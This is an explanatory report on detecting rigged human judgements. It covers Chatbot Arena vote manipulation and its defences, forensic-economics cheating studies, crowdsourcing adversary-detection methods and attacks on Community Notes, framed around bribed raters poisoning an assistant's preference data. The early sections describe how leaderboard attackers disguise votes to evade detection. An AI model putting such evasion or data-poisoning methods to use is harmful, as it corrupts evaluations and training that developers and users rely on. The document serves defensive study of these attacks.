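Another defence, proposed by Huang and colleagues, calculates how likely an ordinary user would be to cast the same votes as the user being checked, and flags that user if the probability is low enough. In the tests by Min and colleagues, this caught random voting and the more powerful of their two methods for exploiting every pairing. But when the attacker made about a fifth of his votes look normal, detection fell to 20% and he kept more than 85% of his gain in rank. The other method was hard to detect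 even without this disguise.

Huang and colleagues ran into the same problem, because an attacker can vote in line with the public leaderboard whenever his own model is absent. They suggested publishing a slightly falsified ranking, so that anyone whose votes followed it would stand out. More falsification made attackers easier to detect but gave honest readers a less accurate ranking.

The third defence filters individual votes rather than accounts. It discards a vote if, based on past results, the losing model had more than a set chance of winning. With the threshold at 90%, Min and colleagues' two methods still moved the target model up ten and nine places. At 70%, the strictest setting they tried, the gains were six and seven places.

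This filter also discards honest votes that are unlikely. If one model truly wins 75% of its contests with another, a 70% threshold removes every vote for the weaker model, which is a quarter of the honest votes on that pair. The filter would remove nothing from the shopping data, because neither choice on an X pair is unlikely.

These tests don't show how well the live site would cope, but Zhao and colleagues provide a little direct evidence. In October 2024 they used a program to submit 100 prompts to the real site, got past its bot checks and cast votes, choosing only ties to avoid distorting the results. About 20% of the answers came from a family of models that its developer released two days later. The site shows new models more often to collect votes quickly, so a developer who rigs the vote at launch can supply a larger share of the model's votes.

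### What the operators have changed

In a note in the paper by Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena's operators said they were "not aware of any attempts to adversarially manipulate the existing leaderboard". This is weak reassurance, because the simulations suggest a careful attacker could escape notice. The site already had bot protection, limits on use and a system for detecting malicious users, and in 2025 it was adding login and more bot checks.

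The rule changes the operators have since announced mostly concern developers' conduct. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please human raters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review and said they were updating their policy.

The same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) used an audit of 2 million contests to argue that a few favoured developers had received disproportionate access to private testing and data. A developer who tests many versions privately and publishes only the best can rank higher through luck, even if no one casts a false vote. Arena denied favouring any developer and replied that all of them may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for.

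Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. If users cast those votes before the model's public release, the score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena now publishes its ranking code and a log of changes to its methods, and it reweights votes to correct for showing some models more often than others. Reweighting does not correct for false votes, and a few hundred of them would matter a great deal for a model with only 1,000 votes. The policy does not describe any login requirement, bot check or vote filter. Some secrecy is reasonable, since Bursztein advises revealing as little as possible to attackers who are probing a system. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether these defences have improved.

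### Stating how much rigging a result would survive

Khosravi and Huo propose that a site publish a number with each claim that one model is better than another. At a confidence level the site chooses, such as 95%, either the claim is true or someone has corrupted more votes than the published number. This guarantee holds no matter how many votes an attacker corrupts, even if the attacker watches the published numbers. If a model wins a fraction ½ + δ of its contests, each new vote adds close to 2δ to the number of forged votes the claim can withstand, or δ if the attacker alters existing votes instead.

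An analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes found that claims about clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. When it assessed all pairs of models at once, it could not certify one version of GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at all. Close rankings can be extremely fragile. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 ratings changed which model came first. They used the whole dataset to pick those two ratings, so the result shows how close the leaders were rather than what an ordinary attacker could do.

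The shopping company can use the same calculation. X's win rate of 52.5% gives δ = 0.025, so its lead across 5,000 judgements could withstand at most about 250 forged judgements or 125 altered ones. The number the company could certify would be much lower, because the method must first rule out chance. Each rater judges ten X pairs, so 25 dishonest raters could account for X's entire lead. If the company thinks it plausible that 5% of its raters have been bribed, it should not train the assistant to prefer X on this evidence.

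## Testing whether reports follow the supplier's interest

Once the company has listed who gains from what and recorded who judged which pair, it can test whether its raters' judgements follow the seller's interest. Economists have run such tests on many other interested reporters. *Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz, 2012) surveys their research on hidden behaviour, from teachers cheating on exams to road builders skimping on materials.

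The basic method is to predict from the supplier's incentive where reports should be distorted and in which direction, then look for the distortion there and check that it is absent elsewhere. That check matters as much as finding the distortion. Honest reporters also have habits and blind spots, but these seldom affect reports only where the supplier would profit. Researchers have used four main designs, each with its own innocent explanations to rule out.

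### Comparison with a disinterested source

Ski resorts publish daily snowfall reports, which skiers use to decide where to go. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, collected about 56,000 of these reports from 437 American and Canadian resorts over four winters. The resorts reported an average of 1.40 inches of new snow a day. Nearby government weather stations recorded 1.08 inches, and a National Weather Service model that estimates snowfall at precise locations gave 1.22.

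This gap could exist without exaggeration, because people build ski resorts where it snows a lot. The matched weather stations were on average 26 miles away in the East and 52 in the West, and the model also partly interpolates between stations. Zinman and Zitzewitz tried to favor the resorts by using the highest of the model's 25 estimates around each mountain, but they still did not rely on the comparison to show exaggeration.

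Hotel reviews present the same difficulty. Anyone can post a review on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepts reviews only from people who booked a night at the hotel through the site, so posting a fake one requires paying for a room. A gap between the two sites' ratings could therefore come from fake reviews, but the sites may also attract different travellers. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared this gap across hotels with different incentives. They argued that an independent hotel with a small owner gains more from fake reviews than a branded chain hotel whose owner has many properties. If the gap exists only because TripAdvisor's travellers are more generous, they should be about equally generous to both kinds of hotel.

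They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews. These estimates assume that TripAdvisor and Expedia users don't differ in how they value independent hotels, beyond the characteristics the study controlled for. The estimates also don't identify which reviews are fake.

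The shopping company can use a trusted set the way the ski study used weather stations. Suppose people with no stake judge a sample of X pairs and choose X half the time, while the ordinary raters choose it 52.5% of the time. This is the same kind of gap as in the ski study. It also has the same problem, since people recruited for a trusted set may have different tastes from ordinary raters.

### The same supplier with and without a stake

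Comparing a supplier's reports at times when its incentive to exaggerate differs controls for anything about the supplier that stays constant, such as a ski resort's location. Resorts probably gain more from exaggerating snowfall at weekends, when more people are free to choose where to ski. Zinman and Zitzewitz found that resorts reported 0.24 inches more snow on weekend days than on weekdays. The government model's estimates differed by only 0.07 inches, which could easily be chance. When the researchers controlled for those estimates, the weekend effect was still about 0.18 inches.

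The effect also varied with the incentive to exaggerate. It was roughly 0.14 inches larger at resorts with expert slopes, whose customers care most about fresh snow, and larger by a similar amount at resorts without a money-back guarantee. These differences are only weakly significant. Most resorts seem to have reported honestly, while perhaps 10% to 15% added half an inch or more at weekends. In January 2009, a popular snow-report app made it easier for skiers to post their own reports from the slopes, and the exaggeration disappeared. Zinman and Zitzewitz caution that other changes, such as slopeside webcams, may have contributed.

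The effect in sumo wrestling is much larger. A wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament, and eight wins guarantee that he rises in the rankings. Duggan and Levitt, in *Winning Isn't Everything*, calculated that the eighth win is worth about 11 places and any other win about three. A wrestler with seven wins on the last day has much more to gain than an opponent who already has eight, so the two can profit from a deal. In results from 1989 to 2000, wrestlers who needed one more win on the last day won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points the day before, and there was none four days before the end. It persisted when Duggan and Levitt compared bouts between the same two men.

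A wrestler who needs to win might also try harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that effort would not explain. The next time the same two wrestlers met, the one who had lost won unusually often, which would fit an agreement to trade wins. The excess disappeared when the media were investigating match-rigging. Wrestlers whom two former insiders had named as honest did no better than usual when they needed a win, while those accused of corruption did extremely well. Together, these patterns make effort a poor explanation for the whole excess, though they don't identify any particular bout as rigged.

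### An excess on the profitable side of a threshold

When a reward depends on reaching a fixed number, manipulation tends to produce too many results just past that number and too few just short of it. If every sumo bout were an independent coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual figures are 12.2% and 26.0%. In 1846 the statistician Quetelet noticed that the recorded heights of French conscripts included too few men just above 1.57 metres, the army's minimum, and too many below it. Men just over the minimum had good reason to be measured as shorter. Pollution readings just below a legal limit, which a later section examines, follow the same pattern.

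This design needs no outside measurement, but it needs a good estimate of what the distribution would look like without manipulation. Effort can also create a pile-up, since people close to a target often work until they reach it.

The company cannot use this design on the X pairs because they have no threshold, but it could use it to check the labelling contractors. If a contractor runs the known-answer test itself and reports the scores, and the pass mark is again 15 out of 20, many scores of 15 and hardly any of 14 would suggest that the contractor was raising scores that fell just short, or letting people retake the test.

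### Patterns too regular to be honest

Some manipulation can be detected because the reports are more consistent with each other than honest ones would be. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt studied Chicago's public schools, where teachers could raise their classes' scores by altering students' answer sheets. They had every answer that third- to seventh-grade students gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, more than 700,000 student-years of data.

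They looked for two signs. The first was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, because the students had not really learned anything. The second was suspicious answers, which they measured in four ways:

- the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions
- unusually similar answers across the class as a whole
- a few questions on which the answers were far more similar than on the rest
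- students who missed easy questions but got hard ones right

Neither sign is convincing evidence of cheating by itself, since a good teacher raises scores and a class may have studied the same topic. But the two signs were almost unrelated among classes unlikely to have cheated. Jacob and Levitt used those classes to predict how many classrooms would show both signs by coincidence, and treated the excess as cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred in 4% to 5% of classrooms a year.

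They also tested the method on data they had altered themselves. To simulate moderate cheating, they changed six answers to correct ones for half the students in a class, and the method detected fewer than 60% of cases. When they simulated a good teacher who produced the same rise in scores, it wrongly flagged the teacher as cheating 2% of the time.

In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions by retesting classes a few weeks after the annual exam. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how specially trained staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of the test and kept the answer sheets under close guard. Of these classrooms, 76 were suspected of cheating, 17 had large gains but normal answers, and 24 were chosen at random. A typical student gains about 15 points a year on the scale used in the study.

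| Classrooms | Reading gain on the annual test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely cheaters | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The comparison classes were needed because students had little reason to try hard on the retest, which could also have lowered their scores. The maths results were similar but less clear. The school system investigated the 29 classrooms with the largest falls. It fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to a later report in the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper.

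The retest also showed which signs were most reliable. The best of the four measures was students getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Blocks of identical answers were a weak predictor of a fall in scores, even though they look like strong evidence. A company that devises its own signs of manipulation should expect some convincing ones to predict poorly too, and should run independent second measurements, or back-checks, before relying on any of them.

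The shopping company could also look for raters who both choose X every time and rush the X pairs. A rater who has already decided to choose X does not need to read the answers, so he may finish those pairs much faster than others. Very few honest raters will do both if the two habits are unrelated among them. But an enthusiast for X might do both, and a cautious paid rater would wait a few seconds before clicking.

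### What digit tests can show about ratings

Auditors often use a test of regularity called Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, such as invoices or populations, the first digit is d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who invent figures often spread the first digits too evenly.

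Benford's law does not apply to ratings. On a five-star scale, the first digit is the rating, so its distribution reflects what people thought of the product. Scores out of 100 also cover too narrow a range, and honest people favour round numbers. Ski resorts reported whole inches 99.8% of the time, a striking but innocent digit pattern. The law can't be applied to the X comparisons either, because they contain no digits.

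Digit patterns can still be revealing when honest behaviour should produce a known distribution. Ritter (2008), in *Forensic Finance*, recounts how two researchers noticed in the 1990s that Nasdaq dealers, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, almost never used odd eighths. Avoiding them kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, which benefited the dealers. The practice ended abruptly once the findings became public, and the lawsuits that followed settled for more than $1 billion. The lack of odd eighths only raised the suspicion of collusion, and the dealers' incentive was needed to explain it.

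The company could reasonably apply Benford's law to its contractors' invoices if the amounts vary widely. For scores out of 100, it could compare how often one rater uses round numbers with how often other raters do on the same items. An unusual pattern might reveal that a rater used a script or invented scores, but it would not show whether the scores are biased up or down, or who benefits.

### A regression for labels

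All of these comparisons ask whether a report is higher than it should be, given what it describes and who made it, when the reporter has something to gain. For labels, the company can write this as

label_ij = q_j + s_i + β × stake_ij + error_ij

Here label_ij is the label that supplier i gives item j, q_j is the item's quality as suppliers in general see it, and s_i is the supplier's usual tendency to label high or low. The variable stake_ij is 1 if supplier i has an interest in a high label for item j, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is how much higher suppliers label items they have a stake in than the items' quality and their own habits would predict. Zinman and Zitzewitz used nearly the same equation, with resorts as the suppliers, the weekend as the stake, and the calendar week as a proxy for actual snowfall.

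The regression works only if the stake varies in two ways. Some suppliers judging an item must have a stake in it and others must not, or the regression will attribute the distortion to the item's quality. If X's seller had bribed every rater, for example, q_j would be high for the X pairs. Each interested supplier must also judge some items in which they have no stake, or the regression cannot separate the effect of the stake from the supplier's rating habits.

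Everyone knows what a ski resort wants, but the company does not know which raters X's seller has paid, so it needs an observable sign of a connection. Suppose 100 of its 500 raters, including the 25 paid ones, came through an agency that also works for the seller. For comparison, the company uses 1,000 pairs in which only one answer recommends brand Y and the two answers are again equally good. The label is 1 if a rater chooses the answer that recommends the brand.

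| Share choosing the answer with the brand | X pairs | Y pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 raters from the agency | 62.5% | 50% |
| 400 other raters | 50% | 50% |

The agency's raters favour X by 12.5 points more than the other raters do, but favour Y no more than the others do, so β is 12.5 points. If every rater judges ten pairs about each brand, the typical chance error in β is between 3 and 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. This error allows for a paid rater's ten judgements all leaning the same way. Treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

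If paid raters always choose X and honest raters choose it half the time, the share of the agency's raters who are paid is twice β, or 25%. Duggan and Levitt use the same arithmetic for sumo, where an excess of 25 points would mean that half the bouts in question were rigged, if rigging explained the whole excess.

Several other things could produce the same β. The agency may happen to recruit raters who sincerely like X or know that it is better. If the company assigns pairs by hand, the agency's raters may also receive the pairs in which X's answer is better, and a quality estimate based on so few judgements may not fully correct for this. A competitor may also have paid some of the 400 other raters to vote against X.

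*Eric Zitzewitz*, a Dartmouth faculty profile, describes a similar problem in ratings. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds that advertised with them, even after accounting for the funds' past returns and expenses. Controlling for quality rules out the most obvious innocent explanation, but the funds may still have had merits that were not recorded in the data.

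To narrow the possibilities, the company can also check when raters began to favour X. If payment is the cause, they should have started when the seller first had something to gain, perhaps at the launch of a new product. Hiding the brand name would be less informative, because it affects both paid raters and sincere fans.

### Ten choices out of ten

If the company has no agency or other connection to go on, it can give each rater his own β and look for extreme values. In the shopping data this reduces to a very simple test. An honest rater who sees ten X pairs, with equally good answers in each, chooses X every time with probability

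(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Among 475 honest raters, the expected number who score ten out of ten is 475/1,024, or about 0.5. All 25 paid raters get that score. A rule that flags everyone with ten out of ten will therefore flag about 25 or 26 people, and its precision, the share of flagged raters who are paid, will be about 98%.

Relaxing the rule to nine or more out of ten would flag about five more honest raters, and relaxing it to eight or more would bring the total number of honest raters flagged to 26. In this example the company would catch no more paid raters, because it has already caught them all. It would have more reason to relax the rule if some paid raters lied only part of the time, a problem discussed later along with how to confirm suspicions.

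The 98% depends heavily on the assumption that honest raters choose X half the time. If X is slightly better and they choose it 60% of the time, the rule flags about three honest raters. At 70%, it flags about 13, and at 80%, about 51, which is twice the number of paid raters. The company should therefore calculate each rater's expected choices from how other people, ideally those in the trusted set, judged the same pairs. The rule could still flag an honest rater who loves X, because the calculation treats his ten choices as independent when they all reflect the same taste.

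### Correcting for many tests

A 1 in 1,024 chance is weaker evidence against a rater when the company has tested 500 of them. Even if nobody were paid, it would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one rater with ten out of ten. If the company has no particular reason to suspect X and tests all 20 brands, with ten pairs per rater for each, it runs 10,000 tests, and about ten of them will flag an honest rater by luck. With 25 correct flags on X, those false flags lower the precision to about 72%.

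The Bonferroni correction is the strictest common remedy. To keep the chance of even one false accusation below 5%, the company divides 5% by the number of tests. With 500 tests, each rater's result must have a probability below 0.0001, so he would have to choose X 14 times in a row, not just ten. With 10,000 tests he would need 18 in a row, and no rater sees that many X pairs.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more forgiving, because it limits the expected share of flags that are false instead of trying to prevent every false flag. The company ranks its results from least to most probable under honest rating. It then finds the last result whose probability is no greater than

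(its rank ÷ number of tests) × the share of false flags the company will accept

and flags that result and everything ranked above it. With 500 tests and a limit of 5%, the 25th result needs a probability of at most 0.0025. Ten out of ten has a probability of 0.00098, so all 25 paid raters are flagged. With 10,000 tests there are about 35 such results, and the 35th needs a probability below 0.0002, so none of them passes.

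The company can therefore catch the paid raters if it tests only X, but not if it searches all 20 brands with the same data. The company can use the table of interests to list the likely targets instead of searching every brand. It should write that list before looking at the judgements, because choosing X after seeing that X looks suspicious is equivalent to testing all 20 brands.

A search within a single test must also account for the number of combinations it covers. Jacob and Levitt looked through every combination of students and consecutive questions for the least likely block of identical answers. They adjusted for class size and exam length because larger classes and longer exams offer more combinations, and the largest classes would otherwise have looked the most dishonest.

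Even when searching all 20 brands, the company can detect that something is wrong with X if it counts flags by brand instead of judging raters one at a time. Without manipulation, each brand should have about 0.5 raters with ten out of ten, and a given brand would have four or more only about once in 600 cases. X has at least 25, which is overwhelming evidence that the judgements on X are unusual, although the count cannot show which of these raters scored ten out of ten by luck.

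The company should also record the brands for which it found nothing, because someone who sees only the result for X cannot tell whether the company ran one test or 20. Griffin and Kruger (2024) warn in *What is Forensic Finance?* that researchers' preference for shocking findings, combined with open-ended methods, can bias what they publish, and they urge investigators to report searches that find nothing.

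## Estimating reliability from agreement between suppliers

The tests in the previous section start from a guess about who gains. If the company has no suspect, it can estimate each rater's accuracy from how often raters agree with one another, without knowing any of the right answers, and give the least accurate raters less weight. Statisticians developed this approach for honest mistakes, and it is much weaker against X's seller, whose raters are accurate about everything except X.

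### The Dawid-Skene model

Most of these methods build on a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes it as follows. Every item belongs to one of several classes, such as spam and not spam, but nobody knows which. Each supplier has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the supplier is to give each label to an item of each true class. A spammer's accomplice, for example, might label legitimate mail correctly 95% of the time but mark 90% of spam as "not spam", a pattern that a single accuracy figure would hide. The model assumes that each supplier's habits stay constant and that suppliers make their errors independently.

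If the company knew the confusion matrices, it could work out how likely an item is to belong to class c:

P(class c, given the labels) ∝ π_c × h₁(label 1 | c) × h₂(label 2 | c) × …

Here π_c is the share of all items in class c, and h_i(label | c) is the probability in supplier i's matrix. If the company knew the classes instead, it could fill in the matrices by counting. It knows neither, so it alternates between the two, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM):

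1. Guess each item's class probabilities, usually from the share of suppliers who chose each label.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and calculate each supplier's confusion matrix and the share of items in each class. An item with a 70% chance of being spam counts as 0.7 of a spam message and 0.3 of a legitimate one.
3. Use the formula above to recalculate each item's class probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

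A supplier who often contradicts reliable suppliers loses influence, so the final labels can differ from a majority vote. But EM finds only the best solution near its starting point, which is usually the majority vote, so the procedure relies on the majority in a way the formula does not require.

### Three raters and two solutions

A simple case shows why the starting point matters. Suppose raters A, B and C each mark the same large set of answers as accurate (+1) or inaccurate (−1). Half the answers are accurate, and rater i is right with probability p_i whether an answer is accurate or not. Multiplying two raters' labels for the same answer gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. If their errors are independent, the average product is

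(2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

This is because each label is the true value multiplied by +1 if the rater is right and by −1 if wrong. Multiplying two labels squares the true value, which gives 1, so only the raters' accuracies remain.

Suppose the average products are 0.48 for A and B, −0.32 for A and C, and −0.24 for B and C. (The raters agree on 74%, 34% and 38% of answers respectively.) Writing s for 2p − 1, the company can isolate A's value:

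s_A² = (s_A s_B)(s_A s_C) / (s_B s_C) = 0.48 × (−0.32) / (−0.24) = 0.64

This gives s_A = 0.8, and dividing the other products by 0.8 gives s_B = 0.6 and s_C = −0.4. The accuracies are therefore 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C, who does worse than chance.

However, 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and the same three products. In this solution, C is the reliable rater, and A and B are usually wrong. Collecting more labels would not show which solution is right, because both predict the same data.

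The final labels depend on which solution is chosen. Suppose A marks an answer accurate, while B and C mark it inaccurate. In the first solution, the odds that the answer is accurate are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3, a probability of 84%. C's vote of "inaccurate" raises this probability, because C is wrong more often than right. In the second solution, there is an 84% probability that the answer is inaccurate.

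The company can choose between the two solutions if it knows the right labels for just five answers. A will get at least three of them right about 99% of the time if the first solution is correct, and less than 1% of the time if the second is. The company could also assume that most raters do better than chance, but an interested party who controls most of the labels on an item can make that assumption false.

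The algebra also requires raters' errors to be independent, which collusion violates. Suppose the company had enough shared judgements to apply the algebra to the X pairs alone, with +1 for the first answer shown and −1 for the second. Honest raters split evenly on these pairs, so the product of an honest rater's judgement and any other rater's averages 0. Two paid raters always agree, so the product of their judgements is always 1. The equations then give the honest raters an accuracy of 50% and the paid raters either 100% or 0%. If the company chose 100%, it would treat the paid raters as always right and follow them on every pair.

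In the real shopping data, the raters' judgements overlap too little for even this mistake to occur. The company can compare a paid rater's ten judgements on X with 40 judgements by other people, only about two of which come from another paid rater. The paid rater agrees with about 52% of the 40, compared with 50% for an honest rater, but chance typically shifts this figure by 8 points. The ten-out-of-ten test in the previous section identified all 25 paid raters from the same judgements because it used the direction of their choices, which measures of agreement don't take into account.

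### Methods built for hostile suppliers

Researchers have adapted these ideas for suppliers who lie or collude. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) assumes that most workers are honest and penalises those who disagree with the others. If four workers give an item one label and a fifth gives it another, the four split a penalty of 1, or 0.25 each, while the fifth gets a penalty of 1. The workers with the highest average penalties are treated as suspects. Workers with sincere but unusual opinions would also get high penalties.

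Colluders can defeat this version by outnumbering the honest workers on the items they attack, because the honest workers then take the larger penalties. A second version gives each side's whole penalty to one worker, spreads these penalties as evenly as possible, and adds them up instead of averaging them. A small group that attacks many items therefore builds up a large total, unless honest workers happen to side with it, as about half of them do on the X pairs.

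In tests on five real datasets, removing up to ten workers raised the accuracy of six ways of combining labels by an average of 9.8%. This shows that the removed workers' labels were unhelpful, but not that the workers were dishonest. Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that even if honest workers never make mistakes, a group of adversaries can make itself indistinguishable from an equally large group of honest workers, so a guess about which group is honest would be right only half the time.

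*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) uses the products from the three-rater example. With 500 raters, the products fill a 500-by-500 table. If every rater follows the simple model, 500 values of s determine the whole table, making it a rank-one matrix. A rater who colludes corrupts only their own row and column.

To estimate A's value, the method divides each of A's products by the other rater's current estimate. In the earlier example, B gives 0.48/0.6 = 0.8 and C gives −0.32/−0.4 = 0.8. An estimate based on a colluder may be far off, so the method discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. It repeats this process for every rater, ignoring minus signs, and then determines which raters are better or worse than chance.

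In theory, the share of dishonest people the method can tolerate shrinks extremely slowly as the crowd grows, and would still be about 16% with ten billion people. When Ma and Olshevsky planted adversaries in 17 public datasets, their method had the lowest error on 16 of them. Other methods did better on some of the original datasets, which had no planted adversaries.

The method needs many items labelled by the same two people. In the shopping data, any two raters share fewer than two of the 20,000 pairs on average, so each entry in the table would be little better than a guess. The company would have to assign items differently, for example by choosing pairs of raters at random and giving both raters in each pair many of the same items.

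Traganitis and Giannakis extend the approach to full confusion matrices. Their method, called subspace clustering, sorts annotators into two groups by whether their patterns of agreement fit together as the Dawid-Skene model predicts. Identifying the honest group requires either one annotator known to be honest or the assumption that most are. In simulations with 60 annotators, the version with one trusted annotator outperformed the alternatives for most proportions of adversaries.

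Those adversaries gave false labels to half the items. When adversaries imitated honest annotators and falsified only a small share of items, the method put everyone in one group and detected none of the adversaries. Each of X's paid raters changes only about five of their 200 judgements.

### A guarantee when most raters are dishonest

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a collector can cope with a dishonest majority of raters if he rates some items himself. He wants to select the best items, such as the top tenth, from a large collection. At least a known fraction of the raters are reliable, meaning that they make independent errors and rank the items roughly as he would. The others can lie in any way and collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The collector assigns items to raters at random, waits for all the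 ratings and then rates a small random sample himself.

The guarantee is that even if most raters collude to lie, the collector can almost certainly choose a set of items nearly as good, on average, as the true best. Neither the collector nor any individual rater has to rate more items as the numbers of raters and items grow.

The method works because reliable raters favour the same items and so form a large block. Liars can form blocks too, but if a fifth of the raters are reliable, there is room for at most five blocks of that size. The collector's own ratings show which block to trust. Without them, no calculation could distinguish honest raters from liars who copied their pattern of ratings but applied it to different items. The same ambiguity arose on a smaller scale with raters A, B and C.

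The price is a very large number of ratings. The number the proof requires from each rater grows in proportion to

1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

where β is the share of items the collector wants to select, α is the share of reliable raters, and ε is the loss in average quality he will accept on a scale from 0 to 1. If the shopping company wanted the best half of its answers, had 95% reliable raters and accepted a loss of 0.1, this would come to about 23,000 ratings per rater, before multiplying by a constant that the paper does not give. It has 200. Steinhardt and colleagues say the true requirement is probably lower, so the result mainly shows that the task is possible.

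The guarantee also covers only average quality. The X pairs are 5% of the company's data, so an average loss of 0.05 could mean that the answers about X are completely wrong and the others perfect.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, also use outside checks, but on the raters instead of the items. They argue that Dawid-Skene and similar methods fail when most raters share a bias. Their system occasionally compares each rater's feedback with something it can verify independently, such as a fact or a safety rule. After each check, it multiplies the rater's weight by exp(−η × error), where η controls how quickly errors reduce the weight. They report that this recovers the right behaviour even when 80% of raters are adversarial. The method works only if dishonest raters do worse on the checks than honest ones, so some of the checks would have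 to involve X, as with known-answer items.

### A rater who lies about one brand

All these methods judge a rater on all his work, which is their main weakness for the shopping company. A paid rater gives at most ten dishonest labels out of 200, so his overall accuracy barely changes. The company should estimate accuracy separately on the items at stake, although that estimate will be much less certain.

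Suppose that the X pairs did have right answers, that X was better in half of them, and that the company knew which half. Honest raters are right 90% of the time on all 200 of their pairs. Paid raters always choose X in the 10 X pairs and are right 90% of the time on the other 190. On average, an honest rater gets 180 judgements right and a paid rater gets 176. The table compares two rules that flag about the same number of people.

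| Rule | Raters flagged | Paid raters among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 or fewer right out of all 200 judgements | 26 | 5 | 20% |
| 6 or fewer right out of 10 judgements on X | 27 | 21 | 77% |

The separate estimate is much better at finding paid raters, but it measures any one person's accuracy only roughly. For someone who is right 90% of the time, the typical chance error is about 2 percentage points with 200 judgements and 9.5 with ten. The rule therefore still flags about six honest raters.

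It also needs correct answers for the X pairs, and if it infers them from the labels, the paid raters' agreement with each other can corrupt them. A trusted set would provide independent answers, but each rater sees only ten of the 1,000 X pairs, so a trusted set covering 100 of them would include an average of one pair per rater. The known-answer items about X described earlier would be cheaper, because the company could give the same few to every rater.

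Another option is to let accuracy vary with the content of the item instead of treating X as a separate dataset. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues, 2016) fits a model of this kind and scores each annotator by how well the other annotators' labels predict his. If the item's features include the brand, such a model can use a rater's other work to steady the estimate of his accuracy on X while still allowing that accuracy to differ. In tests on medical data, the scores separated planted adversaries from helpful annotators. But an annotator who reversed nearly every label was as predictable as one who got nearly every label right, so the score has the same ambiguity as the three-rater example.

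In the original shopping example, accuracy on the X pairs has no meaning because neither answer is better, so the company has to rely on the tests in the previous section.

### Community Notes

Community Notes is the best-documented system that uses patterns of agreement to resist manipulation at scale. It runs on the social network X, formerly Twitter, which has nothing to do with brand X. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The network shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has adopted the same core algorithm, which predicts each rating as

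rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous rater u is. f_u is the rater's position on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political leaning, and f_n is the note's position on the same scale. i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The algorithm estimates these numbers together by matrix factorisation, choosing the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. A note generally needs an i_n above 0.40 to appear.

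The calculation for one note resembles fitting a straight line through a graph, with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The slope is f_n, and the height of the line at a viewpoint of zero determines i_n. Suppose equal numbers of raters have viewpoints of −0.5 and +0.5, all of them are averagely generous, and μ is 0.17. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, the line crosses the middle at 0.5, so i_n is 0.33 and the note stays hidden. If both sides rate it 1, i_n is 0.83. (These figures leave out the penalty, which would lower them.)

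Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the public code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. They added bad raters who voted against notes they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, every note the algorithm published was unhelpful.

In a more targeted attack, the bad raters voted down only helpful notes from one side of the political scale. With about 20% bad raters, the algorithm suppressed every helpful note on that side and left the other side's notes unaffected. In less favourable conditions, such as when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

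To filter out unreliable raters, the algorithm removes anyone whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulations, the filter worked when there were few bad raters, but failed once the untargeted attackers passed about 12%. There were then enough of them to change the outcomes, so their ratings matched. Any filter that scores raters against a consensus they help to form has this weakness.

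A successful targeted attack leaves evidence. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to about 1%, while the rate for other notes rose slightly. A platform could watch for such a change, but it would need a reliable way to tell which side each note belongs to. Truong and colleagues found that the algorithm's own estimates of this can be inaccurate.

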